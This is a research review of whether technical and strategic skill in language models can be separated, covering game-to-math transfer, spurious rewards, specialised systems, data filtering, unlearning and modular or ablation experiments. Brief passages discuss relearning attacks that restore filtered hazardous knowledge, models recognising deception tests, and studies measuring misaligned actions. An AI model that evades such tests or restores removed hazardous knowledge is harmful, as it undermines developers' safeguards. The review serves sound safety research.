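Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Experiments on transfer bear on claim (b), that ordinary training in one skill also raises the other. Most of them train models on games and test them on mathematics. The inseparability thesis concerns whether technical skill brings strategic skill with it, so evidence on transfer from mathematics to games matters more here, but there is less of it.

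### From games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player games, then tested them on mathematics and science. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation over resources. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move. It received a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

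The training method subtracted from each reward the average for that game and player position, because moving first is often an advantage. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. The method then made the reasoning and moves that led to above-average results more likely, and those that led to below-average results less likely. Liu and colleagues repeated this for 400 steps. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

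The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. None of the training games contained questions like those on the tests.

| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
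| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher after self-play than after imitation on all eight tests. Self-play raised its score from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 31% to 40% on graduate-level science questions. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point. The Llama model gained much less, and imitation did better than self-play on two of its mathematics tests.

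To find out what had carried over, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions for three reasoning patterns. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculation, which weighs each outcome by its probability, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because few mathematics problems call for it. Pattern recognition appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

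These percentages show where the model used each pattern, but not where it learned the pattern. The model had probably read mathematics textbooks, where case-by-case analysis is common. The label "pattern recognition" also covers quite different things. In a poker game it meant noticing that an opponent kept betting aggressively, and in a mathematics problem it meant noticing that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three. A general way of working through a problem carried over most clearly, but that is a small part of what a negotiator needs.

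Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, named two obstacles to transfer. One is that a model may learn rules of thumb that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". The other is that a game's rules stay the same throughout, whereas each step in a mathematical solution can change the problem that remains. To get round these obstacles, they had GPT-4 rate the model's reasoning and adjusted the reward:

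*adjusted reward* = *game result* × *φ* + 0.2 × *ψ*

The game result is again measured relative to the average. *φ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, while *ψ* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens from turn to turn. A win worth 0.6 counts as 0.8 if the reasoning scores 1 on both. If the model won by a rule of thumb and its reasoning got worse during the game, the same win counts as −0.2, and training discourages it.

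With the same three games and Qwen3-4B-Base, this method raised AIME 2024 scores from 10% to 20% and scores on another competition, AMC 2023, from 50% to 60%. AIME has 30 problems and this AMC set has 40, so these gains are only three and four extra correct answers. Programming scores rose by 10 points to 78%. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL for comparison, the trained model scored 45% on AMC, below the untrained model, although Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42% to 62%.

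The improvement over SPIRAL is also weak evidence of transfer from strategic skill, because GPT-4 gave higher marks to reasoning that listed cases, calculated expected values or cited general principles. A model trained this way gets some technical instruction along with its practice at games.

### How much of the gain comes from the games

SPIRAL and Stratagem used only three games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had a language model write more games by filling in fixed templates. A second model then programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game on which the two versions disagreed. This left 26 new games in addition to SPIRAL's three.

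Li and colleagues first trained a small model to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, then improved the small model through self-play. They also trained copies of the small model on the same amount of text from Qwen3-32B solving ordinary problems in logic, mathematics and keeping track of objects. The table gives average scores on 13 tests for two of their four models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
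|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Imitation, SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Imitation, ordinary problems | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| Imitation, GameSmith's games | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| The same, then self-play | 64.9 | 48.8 |

The Qwen model gained 17 points from imitating GameSmith's games, but also 15 from the ordinary problems. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from copying a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the reasoning is about. For Mistral-Nemo, the ordinary problems helped more than twice as much as the games, and SPIRAL's games did not help. Self-play, which doesn't involve copying a stronger model, added 0.3 to 2.8 points across the four models.

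Imitating the games helped the Qwen model most with logic (28.5 points) and keeping track of objects (18.9), and less with mathematics (13.2) and knowledge (6.7). Compared with SPIRAL's games, the new ones mainly improved its mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to betting and negotiation games that use arithmetic to score hands and goods. Training on a strategic game can therefore include practice at arithmetic, just as a strategic test can include a technical one.

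Training in more complex social settings may transfer better to other skills. *MARO* (2026) reports that training models in simulated societies of several agents improved their mathematics and instruction following, and that complex settings improved mathematics more than simple ones did. Scores on general knowledge changed little.

### From mathematics to planning, games and other minds

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested over 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, or supervised training, in which the model imitated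 solutions that Qwen3-32B had written with or without extended reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, with extended reasoning | Supervised, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
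| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table. Supervised training with extended reasoning improved performance in mathematics almost as much, but it made the model worse at programming and following instructions. Claim (b) may therefore depend on the training method as well as the skills. Huan and colleagues found that supervised training changed the model's internal representations and word choices more than reinforcement learning did, which could explain why the model got worse at other tasks.

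Planning is the closest of these to strategic skill, and its score rose sharply. But the copy trained without extended reasoning improved by less than 5 points in mathematics and by almost 59 in planning, so the planning gain probably does not come from being better at mathematics. The untrained model may have scored low in planning because it failed to give its answers in the required form. The planning tasks also have no opponent, and none of the study's other tests involves bargaining, bluffing or working out what somebody believes.

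Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, did test strategic games. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned to reason from a larger model's solutions, on textbook-style economics questions. They had the model play ten simple games against itself and counted how often the players reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own move. The rate rose from 59% before training to 69% after. In ten other games, the model's average win rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 49% to 56%. The original and trained models each played only 100 matches against GPT-4o-mini, so the 7-point increase could easily be luck.

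This is a weak test of whether purely technical training produces strategic skill, because the economics questions included game theory, such as strategies for repeated games. The model was therefore trained on how rational players should behave, even though its training never involved playing against anyone.

Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size without the reasoning training. It reached equilibrium in 35% of games, against 59% for the reasoning model before any economics training. Almost all of the difference came from games in which the players take turns (32% against 79%), which can be solved by working backwards from the last move. When both players chose at once, the rates were 37% and 39%. This pattern would make sense if reasoning training mainly improved calculation, but the two models differ in other ways.

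Tests of theory of mind give mixed results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models on three such tests. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a useful pair because DeepSeek made both from the same base model and gave R1 much more training in reasoning, particularly on mathematics and code. R1 scored higher than V3 on ToMBench, a broad test of beliefs, desires and emotions (80% against 76%), but lower on ToMATO, which uses conversations (75% against 78%). R1 also scored lower on HiToM, which asks what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep (55% against 69%).

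R1's HiToM result may reflect the test set-up more than R1's ability. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and R1's wrong answers were concentrated at about that length, so many of them may have been cut off. When the researchers stopped another reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, after at most 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. On ToMATO, reasoning models scored lower in every comparison, by 0.5 to 6 points. The length limit is less likely to explain that result, because R1's errors there were less concentrated in long answers.

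De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that reasoning models coped better with reworded or altered versions of classic psychological tests. The researchers attributed this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. Greater reliability would still make a model a better negotiator, even if its understanding of people had not changed.

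None of these studies trains a model on mathematics or code alone and then tests it at bargaining, bluffing or persuasion. Such an experiment should be fairly inexpensive, because Huan and colleagues' models, before and after training, could play the games that He and colleagues used to compare existing models. A clear improvement at hidden-role games would be better evidence for claim (b) than any correlation between leaderboards. Researchers would have to check that the model hadn't improved only by making fewer illegal moves.

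### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Training can raise a test score without teaching the model anything about the subject. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B mathematics problems and rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded only certain wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

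A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the Qwen model must already have had most of the ability it showed afterwards. Its habit of working through problems in computer code seems to have been important. Before training, it did this in about 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards increased the share of answers that used code to over 90%. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explained that the training algorithm limits how much it changes the model at each step, and that this limit tends to strengthen habits that are already common.

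*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews other explanations and considers the question still open. The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 55% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 4%. Or a strong model may benefit because it produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to a chat format that had initially lowered its score.

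This is a problem for the game studies, which rely heavily on Qwen models and include MATH-500 in their tests. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, but not in the Llama and OLMo models it examined. Training on games might improve Qwen's mathematics by making it more likely to write out its reasoning and end with a clear answer.

Some of SPIRAL's results fit that explanation. Before training, Qwen's base model won 22% of its Kuhn poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 31%, so the base model was probably making basic mistakes, such as failing to give a legal move. After training on all three games, it won an average of 60% across six games. But an instruction-tuned model without SPIRAL's training won 58%, so ordinary tuning can produce nearly the same level of play.

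Other results count against this explanation. Octothinker gained 8 points although it belongs to the Llama family, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. However, its developers had given it extra training heavy in mathematics, so it may have had more ability to bring out than the other Llama model. Liu and colleagues also found that training against an opponent who moved at random did not help, and argued that random rewards therefore could not explain their results. But good moves still win more often against such an opponent, so those rewards were not truly random. A closer check would be to have the model play against itself, with a coin toss deciding the winner.

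Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to study what a model gains from different stages of training. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Two versions scored 3.5% at first. After the same training, with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Random rewards did little for versions saved early in pretraining, but sometimes produced large gains in versions saved after the developers had switched to a more selective, task-focused mixture of text.

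The instructions mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with meaningless strings of tokens but kept a line telling the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without that line, no run ever scored above 23%. Training on the instruction and meaningless text with random rewards was enough to bring out an ability that the model rarely used.

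Models with the same low score before training can therefore differ widely in ability. Two models that bargain equally badly might respond differently to the same mathematics training if only one was pretrained on a lot of text about negotiation. People who use that model don't need to know whether the training taught it to bargain or brought out a skill it already had, since it can bargain either way. But a developer who hopes to build a model without strategic skill does need to know which happened.

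### From transfer to separability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has learned enough in pretraining to score 60 in mathematics and 50 in bargaining, but loses half those marks because it rambles and often fails to reach an answer. It therefore scores 30 and 25. Training on either task teaches it to work step by step and commit to an answer, so it loses only a fifth of those marks and its scores rise to 48 and 40. An experimenter would find strong transfer in both directions.

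Suppose a second model has the same knowledge of mathematics but has learned so little about people that it could score at most 10 in bargaining. The same mathematics training would raise its bargaining score from 5 to 8. The shared component, working carefully towards an answer, improves as much as before, but the model is still a poor negotiator. But if mathematics training also helped the model work out the missing knowledge about people for itself, the limit of 10 would rise.

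Transfer is therefore evidence that two skills share some components under ordinary training, but it does not show that they share every component. The games in these experiments also cover only a little of what strategic skill involves. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information, Kuhn poker has only a handful of possible situations, and even the negotiation game has fixed rules and a clear winner. None of them requires a model to persuade a committee, keep up a lie for weeks or work out how an institution makes decisions. The gains in mathematics may come mostly from learning the technical part of these games.

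A failure to transfer would also be hard to interpret. If mathematics training did not improve a pretrained model's theory of mind, that might be because human writing had already taught the model whatever the two skills have in common. A model trained from scratch on mathematics could still pick up habits of reasoning that are useful for dealing with people. Researchers can't detect this in a model that learned both skills together from the same text, so they need to start with one that has learned very little about people.

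## Building a system with one skill and not the other

A few AI systems are excellent at technical work but have no knowledge of people. They are the simplest examples of a dissociation, in which one skill is present while another is absent or damaged. Developers can also try to produce a dissociation in a language model by keeping material out of its training data or by disabling part of the trained network. These attempts are the most direct evidence on claim (c), the inseparability thesis, and claim (d), that separation is possible but has significant drawbacks.

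### Specialised systems

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from protein sequences and from shapes that scientists had worked out in the laboratory. Its 2020 version was often about as accurate as laboratory methods. AlphaFold cannot bargain, bluff or notice that someone is testing it. Nobody could even ask it about these things, because it only accepts descriptions of molecules.

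AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, proves theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Training on millions of problems reinforced the steps that led to valid proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some of the proofs took up to three days. AlphaProof is a less pure case than AlphaFold because it includes a language model already trained on code and mathematical text, but it still has no way to negotiate.

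AlphaGo is harder to classify. It plans against an opponent, which sounds strategic, but as Carlsmith noted, it models only the game of Go.

Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, has the opposite profile. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so success depends on winning allies and judging whom to trust. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. One part of Cicero predicts what the other players will do and plans its moves, and a language model writes messages that fit the plan. Cicero cannot prove a theorem or fix a program, and its strategic skill does not extend beyond Diplomacy.

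Cicero has strategic skill without technical skill, so it does not count against the inseparability thesis. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems at the level of a school olympiad, do count against it. But few people would claim that technical skill at those levels requires strategic skill. Yudkowsky himself thought a non-agentic theorem prover was plausible.

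### Why leaderboards leave them out

Specialised systems are missing from leaderboards because they cannot attempt the questions. Studies of leaderboards therefore cover only models with broad abilities, so their finding that models are broad reflects how the sample was selected.

Adding a few specialised systems could change the correlation considerably. Suppose that technical and strategic scores correlate at 0.81 across 100 general models. Someone then adds ten specialised systems, each two standard deviations above the general models' average in technical skill and three below it in strategic skill. The correlation across all 110 systems falls to 0.17, although the general models are the same and the two skills are as hard to separate in them as before.

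This does not make 0.17 the correct figure, because the correlation depends on which systems the researchers choose to count. There is no natural way to decide how many specialists to include, or how to give AlphaFold a single score for technical skill when it can do only one technical task. The systems available to count also depend on what developers build. Epoch AI noted that models which at least try to do everything dominate the field, although some prominent specialised models still exist, such as OpenAI's Codex series for programming.

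### Can a specialist do open-ended research?

People who think the two skills are inseparable can reply that none of these systems does science in the full sense. Scientists, not AlphaFold, decide which protein is worth studying, design the experiments and work out whether a surprising result comes from a dirty test tube. Shah made a similar distinction between AlphaFold's work and reasoning about science in general.

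General models have also caught up with specialists in some fields. At the 2025 olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. If broad training is the best way to become good at mathematics, a developer who insists on a specialist will fall behind, as claim (d) predicts.

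The comparison does not show how far the specialist lags behind the general models, because the general models came later and their developers had also trained them heavily in mathematics. A specialist with the same budget might have done as well. It also does not show that the general models solved more problems because they understood people. They may have benefited from the reasoning in human text without needing what it contained about negotiation or deception.

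A laboratory could also combine specialist AI systems and let people do the rest, as Carlsmith suggested for a chief executive's planning. This would avoid building a single system with both skills, but research would go only as fast as people could choose questions and interpret results. If the laboratory replaced those people with a general model that could run AlphaFold as a tool, the combined system would have both skills.

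### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer who wants something broader than AlphaProof could train a language model on text that leaves out strategic material. The closest experiments come from research on preventing misuse, such as attempts to stop a model from learning how to make biological weapons.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They listed technical terms from documents about hazardous biology and flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the last stage of training, another version passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

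The filtered models did no better than chance at judging answers to questions about hazardous biology when they saw each answer separately. They still did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train a model that knew biology but not medicine, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. The model either skipped the medical tokens when learning or saw a blank marker in their place. On medical text, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) did only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance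 on two medical exams, and its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach is to let the model learn the unwanted subject but store it where developers can remove it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Wikipedia with part of it reserved for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For articles labelled as something else, the reserved part was switched off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. Articles with uncertain labels could change the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

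In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch the modules on or off in any combination, so one training run produces many versions of the model. For example, a hospital could use a version with virology while the public uses one without it.

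These modules still work well when many documents are unlabelled. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the model with a module switched off predicted text in that subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. With ordinary filtering, which can't catch unlabelled documents, the figure was 85%. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject such as virology, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that module too. The 60% figure isn't lower partly because knowing English and how scientists write helps a model predict virology papers.

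*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes beyond filtering by training the model, at intervals during pretraining, to be worse at predicting medical text. The table compares the results, including how easily further training restores the missing knowledge. Some of the comparisons are with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge.

| Study | Largest model | Removed | Kept | Cost in general performance | Resistance to relearning |
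|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous biology | General knowledge, common sense, reading | None found | Withstood training on about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Biology, other sciences, humanities | None noticeable on multiple-choice tests | Ten times that of a leading unlearning method |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | The rest of Wikipedia | Training 6% slower | 92 million tokens to relearn, against 13 million after unlearning |
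| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Web text, other code, other papers | Small | About the same as filtering |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | General text | Rises with the strength of suppression | Over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone |

These drawbacks are small enough to make claim (d) look mild, at least for small subjects and small models. Filtering also worked better as models grew. Rathi and Radford tested models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues tested models from 50 million to 5 billion. In both studies, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subject but stayed close on everything else.

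Resistance to relearning is less impressive in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues' test used 300 million tokens, about a two-thousandth of the model's original training data. They acknowledged that anyone who could run a short attack could probably run a longer one, and thought getting good data would be the harder part. The dataset they used and its test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

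Developers may also be able to move knowledge after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The method adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them, and removes them before the model is released.

### The reverse case

Most of this work removes hazardous technical knowledge and keeps the rest, including all the information about people. Anthropic has likewise trained pairs of models, one with harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its training data and one without. Someone who wanted technical skill alone would have to remove the information about people and keep the technical knowledge, which is harder in several ways.

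Strategic material is much more widespread. A document that mentions two rare pathogens is probably about biology, but words such as "want", "offer" and "promise" appear in all kinds of documents. In Roland and colleagues' main experiments, the four removable subjects together made up about 1% of the training text. Text about people makes up a far larger share of the web, and some of it is in technical documents. For example, a bug report may describe how a programmer persuaded a manager to delay a release.

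A model can learn a skill from small amounts of text that its developers failed to filter out. Rathi and Radford recall that the developers of GPT-2, an early language model, tried to train it only on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from stray phrases in them. A model could similarly learn something about persuasion from the acknowledgements and arguments in scientific papers.

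Filtering may also work less well for skills than for facts. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require specific knowledge. Strategic skill includes both precise knowledge, such as a committee's voting rules, and more general abilities, such as sensing when someone is hiding something, which a model could learn from millions of stories.

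Strategic skill would also be easier to relearn than knowledge of dangerous viruses. An attacker who wants to restore the virus knowledge has to find specialist documents, but anyone can download novels, court records and advice on negotiation.

A developer could train only on material known to be technical, as in Hubinger's STEM AI, instead of removing strategic text. This would avoid having to recognise every passage about people, but it would also exclude much of the written reasoning that Shah thought an AI would need to learn to reason.

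There seems to be no published language model with strong, broad technical skill whose developers removed material about people or strategy from its training data. The closest work removes material about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data, and used a list of terms to filter discussion of AI out of some versions. This could reduce one part of strategic skill, a model's knowledge of its own situation. But the paper studied whether stories about badly behaved AI make models behave badly, so it mainly measured how often models chose misaligned actions, not how well they could bargain or recognise a test.

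The LessWrong post *the case for removing alignment and ml research* proposes leaving AI safety and machine learning research out of training data. One suggestion in the comments is to target narrower topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. A model that had never read about those tests might be less able to recognise one, but it would still know a great deal about people.

### Disabling the parts that reason about people

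Researchers can also test whether the skills are separable in models that already have both. If a model uses different parts for mathematics and for understanding people, disabling the parts for understanding people should not make it worse at mathematics.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues looked for such parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as whether Ali had just won or lost a competition. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the change in the model's answer.

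The 0.1% of neurons most important for each task overlapped by 12.9% on average between tasks in the same area, but by only 3.0% between tasks in different areas. Han and colleagues then replaced these neurons' activity on one question with their activity on the other question in the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Neurons disabled | Fall on other tasks in the same area | Fall on tasks in other areas |
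|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is some of the best evidence that large language models use partly different components for formal and social reasoning, even though nobody designed them to. It fits poorly with the idea that theorem-proving and persuasion use all the same components.

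But it does not rule out important shared mechanisms. A neuron's importance score depends on how much its activity changes between the two questions in a pair. A neuron that is equally active for both scores zero, even if the model could answer neither question without it. The method might therefore miss a general process for weighing up possibilities. The social tasks were simple questions about emotions, beliefs, relationships and norms, with no opponent to outwit. Disabling the social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%, so the models kept most of their social ability.

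Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found much less separation. They searched for parameters that matter for theory of mind, using stories such as one in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model has to say what is in the bag and what Sam believes is in it. From the parameters they found, they excluded those most important for predicting ordinary text and changed the rest, which could be as little as about 0.001% of the model.

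Llama 3 8B's average theory-of-mind score fell from 62% to 49%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 67% to 43%. Changing random parameters had no such effect. But the models also became worse at repeating a passage accurately, and most did worse on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The chosen parameters seem to help a model keep track of where words are in a text, which it needs to do to follow Sam's story and for many tasks that have nothing to do with minds.

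The parameters may be less specific to theory of mind than the label "theory-of-mind-sensitive" suggests. In one version of Llama 3 8B, changing them raised accuracy on questions about Sam's false belief from 87.5% to 96%, while scores on most of the other questions fell. Wu and colleagues also tried changing many different numbers of parameters and reported the number that did the most damage to theory of mind, which could exaggerate the effect. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, a model that represents word positions differently. Their results show that one way of damaging theory of mind also damages other abilities, but a more precise method might damage them less.

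### Models with separate modules

The parts may be easier to separate if developers plan for this during training. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) took language models with about a billion parameters and made four copies of each layer, called experts, intended for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which another model had labelled each sentence with the expert that should handle it. They then trained a router to send each token to one expert, and trained the whole system on 939,000 more examples without those labels. The experts largely kept their specialities.

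Removing the logic expert caused a large drop in mathematics scores, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the Llama version rose from 34.7% to 39.0% and the OLMo version from 45.5% to 47.6% without the expert the researchers judged least relevant. On harder competition problems, one version improved by 1.5 points and the other fell by 0.2. A later version of the work, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), reports the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model.

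A model can do mathematics without its social expert, and may even do it better. But removing the language expert reduced performance on all the tests, usually to about the level of guessing. A developer who tried to remove social skill by removing everything a negotiator uses, including language, would also remove mathematical skill.

Removing the social expert still leaves a model with some social knowledge. Every expert began as a copy of a model already trained on ordinary text, so the logic expert started with the same social knowledge as the social expert. Performance on some social tasks also fell when the researchers removed the world expert, which suggests that social ability was not confined to the social expert.

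Damaging a model in another way can remove a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters greatly reduces its ability to produce harmful answers and leaves its general abilities largely intact. When the researchers also stopped the model from refusing, it often produced nonsense instead of a usable harmful answer. But in a control experiment, they could not separate factual knowledge in this way. It may therefore be possible to stop a model from writing manipulative messages while it still knows how manipulation works.

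All these experiments disable parts of a model after it has learned, so they cannot show whether it needed social reasoning to become good at mathematics. Van der Maas and colleagues raised that possibility when they distinguished learning a skill from performing it. Experiments that filter the training data do test what a model needs for learning, but so far they have not removed the subjects that would answer this question.

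### Facts and the ability to work them out

Removing facts from a model is different from removing its ability to work them out. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 100 coins and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A system with knowledge of mathematics but not of people could reason that one coin is better than none, and offer one coin. People often reject offers that low because they find them insulting, so the system would do badly for lack of this fact.

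It could learn that fact by playing. Suppose it finds that people accept an offer of 20 coins 30% of the time and an offer of 40 coins 90% of the time. The first offer earns it 80 × 0.3 = 24 coins on average, and the second earns it 60 × 0.9 = 54. It will now offer 40, so its technical skill has made it a better negotiator even though nobody has told it about fairness or pride.

Under the inseparability thesis, developers cannot remove a system's ability to work out how to deal with people while leaving its technical skill intact. Defenders of the thesis can agree that developers can remove facts. They can accept every result in the table of filtering studies and still argue that a system good enough at science will rebuild what is missing.

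O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked some biology facts but could still use them when supplied, and did well on questions about a relevant paper when given its summary. Similarly, a model that had never read about negotiation might negotiate quite well after reading a short guide, or after searching the web for one. The researchers could block the use of supplied facts by also disrupting the model's processing of the subject, but no defence they tried withstood supplied facts combined with further training.

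None of the filtering studies tests whether a model can work out the missing facts without help. Larger filtered models fall further behind ordinary ones, but this is only weak evidence that they can't work them out. Even the larger models are small, and the main measure was how well they predicted text, which gives them no chance to reason at length. A model capable of original research might behave differently.

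There are also facts that the system could not work out by reasoning alone, such as the name of a committee's chair or which mutations appeared in a particular laboratory experiment. General principles, such as the value of hiding how much one is willing to pay, are easier to derive. A system that receives only formal problems and returns only proofs would have few chances to learn the facts it can't derive, but it could not do most of a scientist's jobs. Isolating a system to keep the skills separate therefore limits its usefulness, even if the training itself is cheap.

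Researchers could test the thesis more directly by training a model without text about people, checking that it is good at technical work, and having it play many bargaining and bluffing games. They could then compare how fast it improves with how fast a model trained on ordinary text improves. If the filtered model caught up within a few dozen games, the filter would have removed little more than facts. If it stayed far behind after thousands of games, despite clear instructions and rewards for winning, it would be a counterexample to the thesis at its level of technical skill.
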